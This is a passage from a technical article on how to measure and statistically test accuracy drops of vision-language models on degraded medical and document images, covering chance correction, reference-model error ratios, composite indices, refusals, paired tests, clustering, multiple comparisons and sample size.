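On chest X-rays, a relative drop of about a tenth corresponds to losing roughly 60% of the margin over guessing. The share of X-ray questions the models could really answer, $k$, fell from about 21% to 8%. These figures are only illustrative because the published numbers are averages over models, and the average of several models' chance-corrected drops generally differs from the chance-corrected drop in their average accuracy. Some models also refused questions, which count as wrong in the study, so their accuracy could fall below 50% without any change in their ability to read an X-ray.

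Refusals cannot explain every large drop in that study. BiomedCLIP cannot refuse, because it only outputs a probability for each class, yet random noise lowered its accuracy on chest X-rays from 0.760 to 0.466. This is an absolute drop of 29.4 points, a relative drop of about 39% and a chance-corrected drop of 113%. A chance-corrected drop above 100% means that the model did worse than guessing, although the confidence interval of 0.425 to 0.510 includes chance level, 0.5.

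A score this close to 50% suggests that BiomedCLIP had shifted towards giving one answer. With equal numbers of normal and diseased cases, accuracy is the average of sensitivity (the share of diseased cases a model detects) and specificity (the share of normal cases it recognizes as normal). A model that labels every image as diseased has 100% sensitivity, 0% specificity and 50% accuracy. Across the models, sensitivity on chest X-rays rose under weak artefacts while accuracy fell. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the artefacts make healthy lungs, which normally look dark, resemble diseased ones. Such a shift cannot be distinguished from random guessing with any of the drop formulas.

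Where a no-image baseline is available, it is often a better floor to subtract than the guessing rate.

### Why weak models look robust

A model whose clean accuracy is near the guessing rate has few points to lose, so its absolute drop is small under almost any image degradation. Dividing the drop by clean accuracy reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it. The table shows two invented models on four-option questions, where the guessing rate $g$ is 25%. Model A loses 10 points under both blur and noise.

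| Model | Degradation | Clean (%) | Degraded (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blur or noise | 90 | 80 | 10 | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| B | blur | 40 | 35 | 5 | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| B | noise | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10.0% | 26.7% |

Under blur, model B is more robust by absolute drop but less robust by relative and chance-corrected drop. Under noise, where model B answers one more question in 100 correctly than under blur, it is more robust by both absolute and relative drop. Only the chance-corrected drop ranks model A as more robust in both cases. None of the three drops shows that model A also gives more than twice as many correct answers as model B on the degraded images.

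The choice of formula can also reverse the ranking of real models. In MedQ-Deg, Janus-Pro-7B had the smallest absolute drop at L2 of all 40 models, 3.12 points from a clean accuracy of 45.29%. InternVL3-78B, which had the highest clean accuracy (74.04%), lost 5.41 points. Their relative drops are nearly equal, at 6.9% and 7.3%. If random guessing scores 25%, however, the chance-corrected drop is larger for Janus-Pro (15%) than for InternVL3 (11%). The true guessing rate is uncertain because the number of options varies, but Janus-Pro has the larger chance-corrected drop as long as that rate is above about 6%.

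However, a model with low clean accuracy can still have a large drop. The three weakest models in MedQ-Deg all have drops among the six smallest, but BAGEL-7B, the fifth weakest, has the second largest at 8.38 points. Across all 40 models in Liu and colleagues' results, the correlation of clean accuracy with the absolute drop at L2 is about +0.25, and with the relative drop it is about −0.28. Both correlations are weak, but their signs differ, so whether a claim such as "better models are less robust" holds can depend on the formula alone.

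A weak model can look robust even when guessing hardly matters. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 18 systems on OCR-Robust, a benchmark of questions about text, charts and tables in images. Most of the answers are free text, which is hard to guess. On the charts, tables and geometry diagrams, the system with the highest average retention (0.982) also had the lowest clean accuracy (26.36%). It was a pipeline in which one program extracts the text and GPT-5.1 answers from that text alone. The few questions it could answer were probably the easy ones, with large print or simple layouts that stay readable after degradation. A stronger system also answers questions that depend on fine detail, and it gets those wrong first as the images degrade.

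For these reasons, a report has to give clean accuracy alongside every drop. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with one model that falls from 0.80 to 0.75 on a changed test set and another that falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second model's drop is almost three times as large, but it is still slightly more accurate after the change.

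Their own solution, which they call effective robustness, compares each model with others of similar clean accuracy. They define a baseline $\beta(x)$, the accuracy on the changed test set that one would expect from a model with clean accuracy $x$, and subtract it from the accuracy that the model really achieved:

$$\rho = A_{\text{degraded}} - \beta(A_{\text{clean}})$$

A rough straight-line fit to the 40 models in MedQ-Deg gives an expected L2 accuracy of $0.957\,A_{\text{clean}} - 3.1$ points. GPT-4.1-mini scores 2.4 points above this line, the furthest of any model, while BAGEL-7B scores 3.2 points below it. Janus-Pro is still 2.0 points above the line, so its small drop is unusual even for a weak model. However, effective robustness depends on which models are used to fit the line, and it can't show whether all of them are fragile.

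Taori and colleagues also warn that a robustness method with a positive value is not necessarily useful. Training that lowers clean accuracy can shrink the drop without improving accuracy on degraded images, so they also measure whether the method raises accuracy on the changed test set.

### Errors compared with a reference model

Some degradations are harder than others for every model, and in a plain average the hard ones dominate. ImageNet-C deals with this by dividing each model's errors by those of a fixed reference, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the first version of their paper, define the corruption error for degradation type $c$ by adding up the error rates over five severity levels:

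$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruption types. An mCE of 70% means that the model makes, on average across types, 70% as many errors as AlexNet.

The mCE is not a drop, since it includes the errors that the model already makes on clean images. The relative form first subtracts these from both models:

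$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left( E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}} \right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left( E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}} \right)}$$

The two versions can disagree about whether a model improves on the reference. Suppose the reference has an error rate of 40% on clean images and 60% on degraded ones, while a newer model has 20% and 42%. The newer model's corruption error is 42/60, or 70%, a clear improvement. Its relative corruption error is (42 − 20)/(60 − 40), or 110%, slightly worse than the reference. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real classifiers. Total errors on degraded images fell from AlexNet to ResNet, a later and much more accurate design, but robustness itself appears to have declined when measured by relative corruption error.

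Saxena and colleagues applied the mCE to vision-language models in VLM-RobustBench. Their reference model on the MMBench questions is Gemma-3-12B, which has the lowest clean accuracy. In the table, the third column is each model's clean error rate divided by Gemma's. The last column is the mean absolute drop over all 133 settings, which can be calculated from other numbers in the paper.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean errors, as % of Gemma's | mCE (%) | Mean drop (points) |
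|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 63 | 62.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 67 | 70.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 79 | 77.5 | 1.9 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 79 | 78.2 | 2.1 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 78 | 79.2 | 2.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 74 | 81.2 | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 91 | 92.0 | 2.7 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 93 | 98.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 100 | 100.0 | 2.8 |

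The mCE is close to the ratio of clean errors for every model, so here it mostly measures ordinary accuracy. InternVL3.5-8B lost more points than Gemma on average but has a much better mCE because it started with fewer errors. Saxena and colleagues recommend the mCE for ranking models by robustness, but it is better suited to choosing a model for use on poor images, where the total number of errors matters regardless of cause.

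In the relative form, the ratio becomes enormous if the reference model loses almost nothing under some degradation, because the denominator is close to zero. In MedQ-Deg, GPT-4.1-mini gained 0.8 points under noise, so using it as the reference would make the ratio negative for every model that lost accuracy. A weak reference model that clearly loses accuracy avoids this, but it also makes newer models look good on the plain mCE.

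In VLM-RobustBench, "relative corruption error" means the share of the image's benefit that is lost. It does not use a reference model, so it is not comparable with the similarly named ImageNet-C measure, which does.

### Worst cases and severe failures

The average drop can be small even when one type of degradation is very harmful. In MedQ-Deg, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a mean drop of 3.7 points over the five categories of degradation, compared with 4.2 for GPT-5. But Gemini's largest drop is 8.0 points, for motion (mostly rotation), while GPT-5's largest is 6.4, for artefacts. On this evidence, a hospital whose images often arrive rotated would prefer GPT-5 or correct the rotation first.

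The worst-case drop is the largest drop over all settings. Adding settings can only raise it or leave it unchanged, so a worst case from the 133 settings in VLM-RobustBench is not comparable with one from the 15 in OCR-Robust. A single extreme setting can also determine the result for every model. The largest of many measured drops also tends to be too high, because it often comes from an unlucky run.

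Saxena and colleagues also use the severe-failure rate, the share of settings in which accuracy falls by more than a tenth of its clean value. It is useful alongside the worst-case drop because the two can rank models differently. Molmo2-8B has the largest worst-case drop on MMBench, 33.9 points, but exceeds the severe-failure threshold in only 6 of 133 settings. InternVL3.5-4B has a smaller worst-case drop, 30.5 points, but exceeds the threshold in 13.

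The threshold for a severe failure is relative to clean accuracy, so a smaller drop counts as severe when clean accuracy is lower. Gemma-3-12B scores 85.3% on MMBench, where a severe failure is a drop of more than 8.5 points, and it has 11 severe failures. On MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question, it scores 33.0%, so the threshold falls to 3.3 points, and it has 36 severe failures. However, its worst drop on MMMU-Pro is 9.9 points, compared with 32.1 on MMBench. The threshold is lenient for medical questions with two options. A model with 60% clean accuracy could lose 6 points, more than half of its 10-point margin over guessing, without a severe failure.

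### Composite indices

Some benchmarks merge several measures into a single score. OCR-Robust's index, the CRI, is the cube root of a product of three numbers, which are clean accuracy, average retention and worst-case retention (the lowest degraded accuracy divided by the clean accuracy):

$$\text{CRI} = \sqrt[3]{A_{\text{clean}} \cdot \text{RCR} \cdot \text{WCR}}$$

RCR is average retention and WCR is worst-case retention. Multiplying them is meant to stop a high score on one from making up for a very low score on another. On the benchmark's images of documents, receipts and similar items, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same index but very different profiles.

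| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average retention | Worst-case retention | Lowest degraded accuracy (%) | CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.58 | 0.986 | 0.882 | 53.4 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.69 | 0.911 | 0.799 | 59.7 | 0.816 |

GPT-5.2 answers more questions correctly even in its worst condition, while GPT-5.1's accuracy changes much less when the image gets worse. The index doesn't show either fact, although someone choosing a model for poor scans would want the first and someone studying robustness would want the second.

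The CRI multiplies clean accuracy by worst-case retention, which has clean accuracy in its denominator, so the product of the two is the lowest degraded accuracy. The CRI is therefore the cube root of the product of average retention and the lowest degraded accuracy. This gives the model's result in its single worst condition far more influence than the description of three balanced factors suggests.

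### A 36-point drop

In the question-answering part of MedFM-Robust, Cui and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 36.1 points from a clean accuracy of 67.0%, which left it at about 31%. This is a relative drop of 54%, or 86% after correcting for chance if each question had four options. GPT-4o-mini lost about 6 points from 50.0%, a relative drop of 12%, and MedGemma lost 3.1 points. Gemini had the largest drop and also ended with a lower accuracy than GPT-4o-mini, so its high starting point does not explain the result.

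In MedQ-Deg, the same model had almost the same clean accuracy, 67.39%, but lost only 0.21 points at L1 and 5.39 at L2. Both benchmarks draw on OmniMedVQA. MedFM-Robust probably includes harsher degradations, but its average also covers mild levels.

Refusals or unreadable answers could explain much of the gap. Overall accuracy is the share of questions that receive a usable answer multiplied by the accuracy of those answers:

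$$A = r \cdot a$$

If degradation lowered the accuracy of Gemini's usable answers by 5.4 points, as at L2 in MedQ-Deg, $a$ would be 61.6%. For overall accuracy to be 30.9%, $r$ would then have to be 50%, with half of the replies being refusals, empty, cut off or in a format that the scoring software could not read. A software fault or a length limit could produce a share that large. Cui and colleagues do not say how they extracted answers or scored refusals, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether Gemini misread the images or failed to give usable answers. Reporting $r$ for both clean and degraded images would make it possible to tell.

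There is good evidence that refusals can change a score this much. Cheng and colleagues sorted every reply by hand into normal, abnormal, poor image quality, or refusal, and counted the last two as wrong. On chest X-rays with weak motion artefacts, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 0.809 when the prompt demanded a one-word category and 0.331 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. They attribute the difference to refusals, which were more frequent with the second prompt. The images were the same, so a benchmark that used only the second prompt would have underestimated what GPT-4o could detect.

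### When accuracy rises

Some drops are negative. GPT-4.1 rose from 66.00% to 66.50% at L1 in MedQ-Deg, and GPT-4.1-mini from 65.21% to 65.87%. There are several possible reasons for gains like these:

- Chance is the simplest, since a gain of half a point is only 5 questions in 1,000.
- The degradation may remove a distraction. Slight blur can suppress grain, and cropping can remove empty background.
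- The model may refuse less often, or follow the required answer format more often, on the altered images.
- A general shift towards one answer can raise the score if that answer happens to be common among the correct ones.
- The mix of questions may change. The radiologists' review of MedQ-Deg removed some degraded versions, so the clean and degraded averages may not weight the questions equally.

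By L2, the two GPT-4.1 models had fallen 4.00 and 3.54 points below their clean scores, so none of these results means that the model generally performs better on degraded images.

A clean score that is too low by chance can also make a model appear to gain from degradation across a whole benchmark, because every drop is calculated from the same clean score. In VLM-RobustBench, Qwen3-VL-4B scored an average of about half a point higher on degraded MMMU-Pro images than on clean ones over 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model makes little use of the images. They may be right, since the images raised its score by only 7.1 points. But half a point is fewer than 3 of the 532 questions. If the model was unlucky on 3 questions in the clean run, all 133 drops would be too small by the same amount, and averaging them would not remove the error.

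Replacing negative drops with zero (clipping), on the grounds that degradation cannot really improve accuracy, biases the mean drop upwards. If a degradation has no effect and two measurements give drops of +1 and −1 points, the true mean is 0, but clipping gives a mean of 0.5. If measured drops are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, clipping gives an average drop of about 0.4 points. Testing more degradation types does not reduce this bias, because each type's drop is biased in the same way. Smaller test sets increase the bias because their results scatter more, so clipped drops from benchmarks of different sizes are not comparable.

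In MedQ-Deg, GPT-4.1-mini's drops in the five categories are 1.6, −0.8, 1.4, 3.1 and 2.5 points, with a mean of 1.56. Clipping the negative value to zero would raise the mean by about 10%, to 1.72. This bias is largest for the most robust models because they have the most drops near zero, so clipping also makes them look more like the others.

OCR-Robust's formula for average retention includes this kind of clipping, counting any retention above 1 as 1, but not all the published figures follow the formula. Cheng, Wu and Chang report an average retention of 0.998 on documents for Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking and a worst-case retention of 0.932. With one of the 15 conditions at 0.932, the clipped average could not exceed 0.9955, even if the other 14 were at the maximum of 1. An average without clipping could reach 0.998, so they may not have clipped the values when calculating it.

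## When is a drop larger than chance variation?

If researchers repeated a benchmark with 500 different questions of the same kind, the accuracy drop would be slightly different. A drop is evidence of harm only if it is larger than this chance variation. The size of the variation depends mainly on how many individual answers change, which readers can't work out from the accuracies before and after degradation alone.

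### Comparing answers in pairs

Suppose a model answers 500 questions with clean images, then answers the same questions after someone blurs the images.

| | Right after blurring | Wrong after blurring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 310 | 40 | 350 |
| Wrong on the clean image | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| Total | 335 | 165 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 67%, a drop of 3.0 points. A paired comparison looks only at the answers that changed, here $b = 40$ from right to wrong and $c = 25$ from wrong to right. With $n$ questions, the drop and its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) are

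$$\text{drop} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error is 1.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.15 to 6.15 points, so it just includes zero.

An unpaired analysis treats the two runs as if they had used different questions. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30/500 + 0.67 \times 0.33/500}$, or 2.9 points, and its interval runs from −2.8 to 8.8, 1.8 times as wide as the paired interval. The paired interval is narrower because some questions are easy in both runs and others are hard in both, and subtracting question by question removes this variation in difficulty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calls the gain in precision "free" and recommends paired analysis whenever two sets of answers cover the same questions.

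The same two accuracies can provide very different evidence of a drop, depending on how many answers changed. If 15 answers had turned wrong and none had turned right, accuracy would still fall from 70% to 67%, but the interval would run from 1.5 to 4.5 points. With 100 answers turning wrong and 85 turning right, it would run from −2.3 to 8.3 points. Benchmarks should therefore publish both counts, $b$ and $c$, as *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) does beside each p-value in its comparisons of language models.

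When a paper gives only accuracies, readers can roughly estimate the paired standard error of a drop from the standard error of a single model's accuracy, $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the two were usually close across more than 100,000 pairs of models. For an accuracy of 70% on 500 questions, the estimated standard error is 2.0 points. The true figure is probably smaller for mild degradations, since one model's answers to nearly identical images should agree more than the answers of two different models.

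McNemar's test turns the two counts into a p-value. If blurring had no effect, a changed answer would be equally likely to go either way. The test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{15}{\sqrt{65}} = 1.86$$

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.063), which is just above the usual 5% limit.

An exact version of the test uses the binomial distribution and gives 0.082 for the same counts. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 settings with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test had an average false-positive rate of only 2%, against a nominal 5%, so it misses real differences more often than necessary. They recommend the plain formula or the "mid-p" version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed split from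 each tail and gives 0.064 here. They advise against the exact test and the "continuity-corrected" formula. *MRI-Eval* (2026) still uses the exact test when fewer than 25 answers differ and the corrected formula otherwise. The choice of version matters little when hundreds of answers change.

A non-significant drop does not show that a model is robust. To show that, researchers can choose the largest drop they would consider negligible and check whether the 90% confidence interval for the drop lies within that margin. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two classifiers of endoscopy images, uses a margin of 3 points. In the worked example, the interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the data show neither a drop at the usual 5% level nor that any drop is negligible.

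### Questions that share an image

The formulas above assume that each question provides independent evidence. Medical question sets often include several questions about the same image, and benchmarks then make several degraded copies of it. If a scan is unusually hard to read, the model may fail on every question about it, across all the copies.

The design effect measures how much this clustering inflates the variance:

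$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of items per cluster, and $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example with $\rho = 0.01$, where this factor is 1.04 for clusters of 10 and 1.41 for clusters of 100.

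In MedQ-Deg, one question can have six degraded versions (three types at two levels), so 500 questions would produce 3,000 clean-degraded pairs. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the design effect would be 3.5, and the 3,000 pairs would carry as much information as about 857 independent ones. The real $\rho$ is unknown but unlikely to be tiny, because all six comparisons use the same clean answer, so a lucky guess on the clean image makes all six drops look larger.

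Miller measured how much allowing for clustering raises the standard error on language tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. MGSM repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, which is closer to testing one image in several degraded versions. Its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a third test, the increase was only 10%.

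For a paired comparison, the clustered standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}} \Big( \sum_{i \in \text{cluster}} (d_i - \bar{d}) \Big)^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the clean score minus the degraded score on item $i$, and $\bar{d}$ is the average drop. Adding the deviations within a cluster before squaring them lets shared failures reinforce one another.

A bootstrap gives the same kind of result without a formula:

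1. Draw images at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each drawn image, include all its questions and all its degraded versions.
3. Calculate the drop.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the drops as the interval.

*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, a 2026 paper on code generation, draws whole questions in this way because each of its 304 questions appears under many conditions, and drawing single rows would understate the uncertainty. Similarly, when a patient contributes several images, the unit to draw is the patient, which requires knowing which images belong together. In the collections that Cheng and colleagues used, each MRI or OCT scan supplies several images, and the chest X-ray collection does not give the number of scans per patient, so their 200 images per task may come from fewer than 200 people.

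### Random noise, random replies and option order

Some variation would remain even if the questions never changed, because Gaussian noise is random and two noisy copies of an image at the same severity level differ. In Hao and Floresca's study, the breaking step was the same in all four noise draws, but the share of items that MedGemma still answered at that step, rather than declining to answer, ranged from 62.9% to 68.0% on retinal photographs and from 82.0% to 85.2% on VQA-RAD. Benchmark makers can average over several draws, and they should give every model the same noisy files.

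Language models add randomness of their own if the software samples their replies. Wang separates the two sources:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance from the choice of questions} + \text{variance from random replies}$$

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the variation from randomness in a model's answers, but not the variation from the choice of questions. In one example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models is about 11 points when their results are not paired by question. Pairing lowers it to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

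Liu and colleagues ran each MedQ-Deg test three times at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's own answer probabilities unchanged. In Miller's simplified case, where question difficulty is evenly spread, three runs cut the standard error of an accuracy by 25% compared with one run, and infinitely many runs would cut it by 42%. The spread between the three averages is not a valid error bar for the benchmark, because every run uses the same questions. A model that always gives the same reply to a given question would show no spread, yet its accuracy would still change with a new set of questions. Three runs on 500 questions also do not give 1,500 independent answers, so the correct procedure is to average the runs for each question first and then compare the 500 averages.

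Lowering the temperature to zero makes replies repeatable but does not remove the uncertainty. In Miller's example, a single sampled reply per true/false question has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from randomness in the replies and can be removed by averaging several replies per question. At temperature zero the variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from the questions. When the model's answer probabilities are available, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability of the correct letter, which removes the random part without changing the model's behaviour.

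A useful check is to run the clean images twice and calculate the "drop" between the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from one unchanged model. If 50 of 500 answers change between two clean runs, most of the 65 changes in the worked example were probably not caused by blur.

The software that extracts answers can also create or hide a drop. Hao and Floresca compared the letter with the highest probability against the letter in a freely written reply, on about 120 items per dataset. For MedGemma, the two matched at least 96.6% of the time. For LLaVA-Med, another medical model, the most probable answer was "no retinopathy" for every retinal photograph, but the written answer was "mild" for 112 of 120. The model's accuracy on those photographs would depend almost entirely on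 the scoring method. Researchers need to choose one method in advance and use it at every severity level.

Option order had an even larger effect in their study. When they reversed the options for the selected items and left the clean images unchanged, only 85.5% of the retinal photographs, 67.2% of the VQA-RAD items and 39.6% of the skin photographs remained confidently correct. A third order, which put the option to decline in the middle, gave 86%, 75% and 36%. It also moved the breaking step for noise on VQA-RAD from 8 to 12, whereas resampling the items moved it by at most one step. An interval calculated from a single option order does not include this uncertainty. Using the same order for clean and degraded images makes the comparison fair, and repeating the test in several orders shows how much the result depends on order.

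### Following only the answers that were right at first

Some studies degrade only the images that a model first answered correctly. This makes the drop look larger than it is, because some of those answers were correct by chance.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 yes/no questions and guesses at the other 400. On the first run it gets about 800 right. If researchers keep only those 800 questions and ask them again with the same clean images, the model gets the 600 it knows and about half of the 200 it had guessed correctly, or about 700 in total. Accuracy appears to fall from 100% to 87.5%, even though the images haven't changed. Over all 1,000 questions it would have stayed at about 80%, because the model would also have guessed correctly on about half of the 200 questions it first got wrong, which the selection excludes.

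Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Regressive research*, a paper on studies of unconscious perception, describes an extreme case in which the test used for selection is no better than a coin toss. Chance alone then determines who is selected, so the group's average on the next measurement is about the same as everyone else's.

Hao and Floresca's method involves no random replies, but the option order was arbitrary, and the results for the selected skin photographs show how much it contributed. In the original order, 33.1% of all 10,015 skin photographs met the criteria. In the reversed order, 39.6% of the selected photographs still met them, hardly higher than the rate among all the photographs. The comparison is rough because the selected sample has a different mix of diseases, and because reversing the options also puts the option to decline first, which may itself change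 the answers.

For skin photographs under noise, the breaking step was 3 in all three option orders. In the original order, the share of confidently correct answers had fallen from 100% by that step, but in the other two it started below 40%. Part of the steep early decline in the curves may come from answers so fragile that almost any change would have altered them.

To avoid this problem, researchers can select items with one run or option order and measure the clean baseline with another, so that lucky answers during selection don't inflate accuracy at level 0. Or they can follow every item, including those the model first got wrong, which gives both counts that McNemar's test needs.

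### The p-values in Cheng and colleagues' study

For each task, Cheng and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from their 200 images, calculated the accuracy in each, and used the standard deviation of those accuracies divided by 5 as the standard error. They then compared accuracy with and without weak artefacts using two-tailed t-tests.

Dividing by 5 has no statistical basis, because the standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the standard error. The division makes the interval five times too narrow, though the printed intervals do not seem to include this mistake. BiomedCLIP's accuracy on brain MRI was 0.770, with a sensitivity of 0.950, which implies a standard error of about 0.027.

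| Method | 95% interval for an accuracy of 0.770 |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the bootstrap samples | 0.717 to 0.823 |
| The same, divided by 5 | 0.759 to 0.781 |
| Printed in the paper | 0.720 to 0.820 |

The interval endpoints quoted in the paper are also all multiples of 0.005, or one image in 200, as expected if they mark the middle 95% of the bootstrap accuracies. The intervals for single accuracies therefore look sound, unless images are clustered by patient.

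The p-values are more doubtful. A t-test on the 200 images would be a reasonable approximation, especially if paired. A t-test on the 1,000 bootstrap accuracies would not, because it treats each resample as a new observation. If each set of accuracies has a standard deviation of 0.03, the test statistic for a difference $\Delta$ with $B$ bootstrap samples is

$$t = \frac{\Delta}{0.03\sqrt{2/B}}$$

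With 1,000 samples, any difference above about 0.26 points, or about half an image out of 200, would be significant. With 100,000 samples, the threshold would be 0.026 points. The researchers could make any difference significant by drawing more samples, without adding data from any more patients.

The paper does not specify which data went into the t-tests, but its results suggest that the data were not simply the 200 images. In one chart, $p < 0.001$ is the default for comparisons. If 13% of answers changed, as in the worked example, a paired test on 200 images would need a drop of more than 8 points to reach $p < 0.001$, but the average drops were all below 7 points.

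The paper reports $p < 0.001$ for GPT-4o's 8.9% relative gain on brain MRI images with a weak bias field. No model had a clean accuracy above 0.770 on that task, so this was a net gain of at most 14 correct answers. McNemar's test would give such a small p-value only if no more than two answers changed from right to wrong. This is possible, particularly if the gain came from fewer refusals, but it would be surprising. Either a t-test on bootstrap samples or a standard error five times too small would easily explain the paper's p-values.

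The largest effect, BiomedCLIP's loss of accuracy on noisy chest X-rays, is larger than chance variation by any reasonable test. The model got a net 59 fewer images right. Even if every image it first got wrong had become right, a net loss of that size would give $z = 4.7$. The smaller drops need a new analysis, which anyone can do because Cheng and colleagues published each reply with its hand-assigned category.

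### Many comparisons at once

A benchmark with 40 models, 18 degradation types and two levels has 1,440 comparisons with clean accuracy. If no degradation had any effect, about 72 of these would still be significant at the 5% level, half of them apparent drops and half apparent gains. They would probably cluster by model, because all of a model's comparisons use the same clean accuracy, which may be high or low by chance.

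The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. For 1,440 comparisons, the limit becomes 0.000035, and a drop has to exceed 4.1 standard errors instead of 1.96, or almost 7 points in the example with 500 questions. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It divides the 5% limit by 1,440 for the smallest p-value, by 1,439 for the next, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among the drops declared significant, which suits a first search for harmful degradations.

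The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researchers made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies it to all pairs of models, including those a user might not report. *MRI-Eval* corrects for its nine question categories within each pair of models but not for the number of pairs, so some chance differences can still appear significant. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) adjusts the p-values of all 273 main comparisons but not the intervals beside them, so an interval can exclude zero even when the adjusted test is not significant.

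Researchers often don't need to correct for 1,440 comparisons. If they name one main comparison before collecting the data, such as the average drop at the highest degradation level, they can test it at the full 5% significance level and treat the rest as exploratory.

### How many questions are enough?

The required number of questions depends on the size of the drop $\delta$ and on the share $s$ of answers that change in either direction. To have an 80% chance of finding a real drop at the 5% level, a paired test needs about

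$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(s - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

This is Miller's sample-size formula rewritten for answers scored as right or wrong. If 13% of answers switch between right and wrong, detecting a 2-point drop takes about 2,500 questions. The table gives other cases.

| True drop | 10% of answers change | 20% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 5,900 |
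| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |

These numbers apply to a single test with independent questions. If the questions are correlated and the design effect is 1.5, each number rises by half. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises them further.

If 13% of answers change, the smallest drop that a test with 500 questions (the number of samples in MedFM-Robust) can reliably detect is about 4.5 points. With 200 images, as in the study by Cheng and colleagues, it rises to about 7 points. The average drop at the mild level of MedQ-Deg was 1.2 points, so benchmarks of these sizes would usually miss a drop that small in a single model under a single degradation.

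Small test sets are common in medical imaging. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference. The median classification test set had 500 images, and only 13% of the classification papers reported a significance test. The typical lead over the second-best method was 1 point of accuracy. They estimate that supporting a claim of that size requires at least 4,000 test images, eight times the median. This is fewer than the table gives for a 1-point drop, mainly because they estimate whether an observed lead is likely to be real, rather than how often a study would detect a real one.

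Even large gaps can be inconclusive in a short test. Huang, Samvelian and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models*, gave five models that accept images the same 106-question radiology exam. Gemini 3 Pro answered 81 questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 69, a spread of 11 percentage points. Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two sets of answers, gave a p-value of 0.281. The models may still differ in accuracy, because an exam of this length can reliably detect only a gap of about 15 percentage points if two models differ on 30% of their answers.

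## Why do averages over different tasks mislead?

MedQ-Deg has enough items to keep chance variation in its overall scores small, but its tables give two very different accuracies for the same 40 models on the same degraded images. The models average 36.6% over six capabilities and 58.8% over five categories of degradation. Both figures are correct, but they differ because they weight the same answers differently. The choice of weights also affects which model ranks first.

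### Two averages of the same answers

In a micro-average every question counts equally, so large tasks dominate. In a macro-average every task counts equally, however few questions it has. If task $k$ has $n_k$ items and accuracy $A_k$, and there are $K$ tasks, then

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_k n_k A_k}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k A_k$$

Liu and colleagues sort their questions into six capabilities. Clinical understanding is almost entirely naming the disease in the image, imaging perception is mostly counting, and anatomical recognition is identifying body parts. The other three cover reasoning about diagnosis, treatment and basic science. The table compares two models on L1 and L2 images together.

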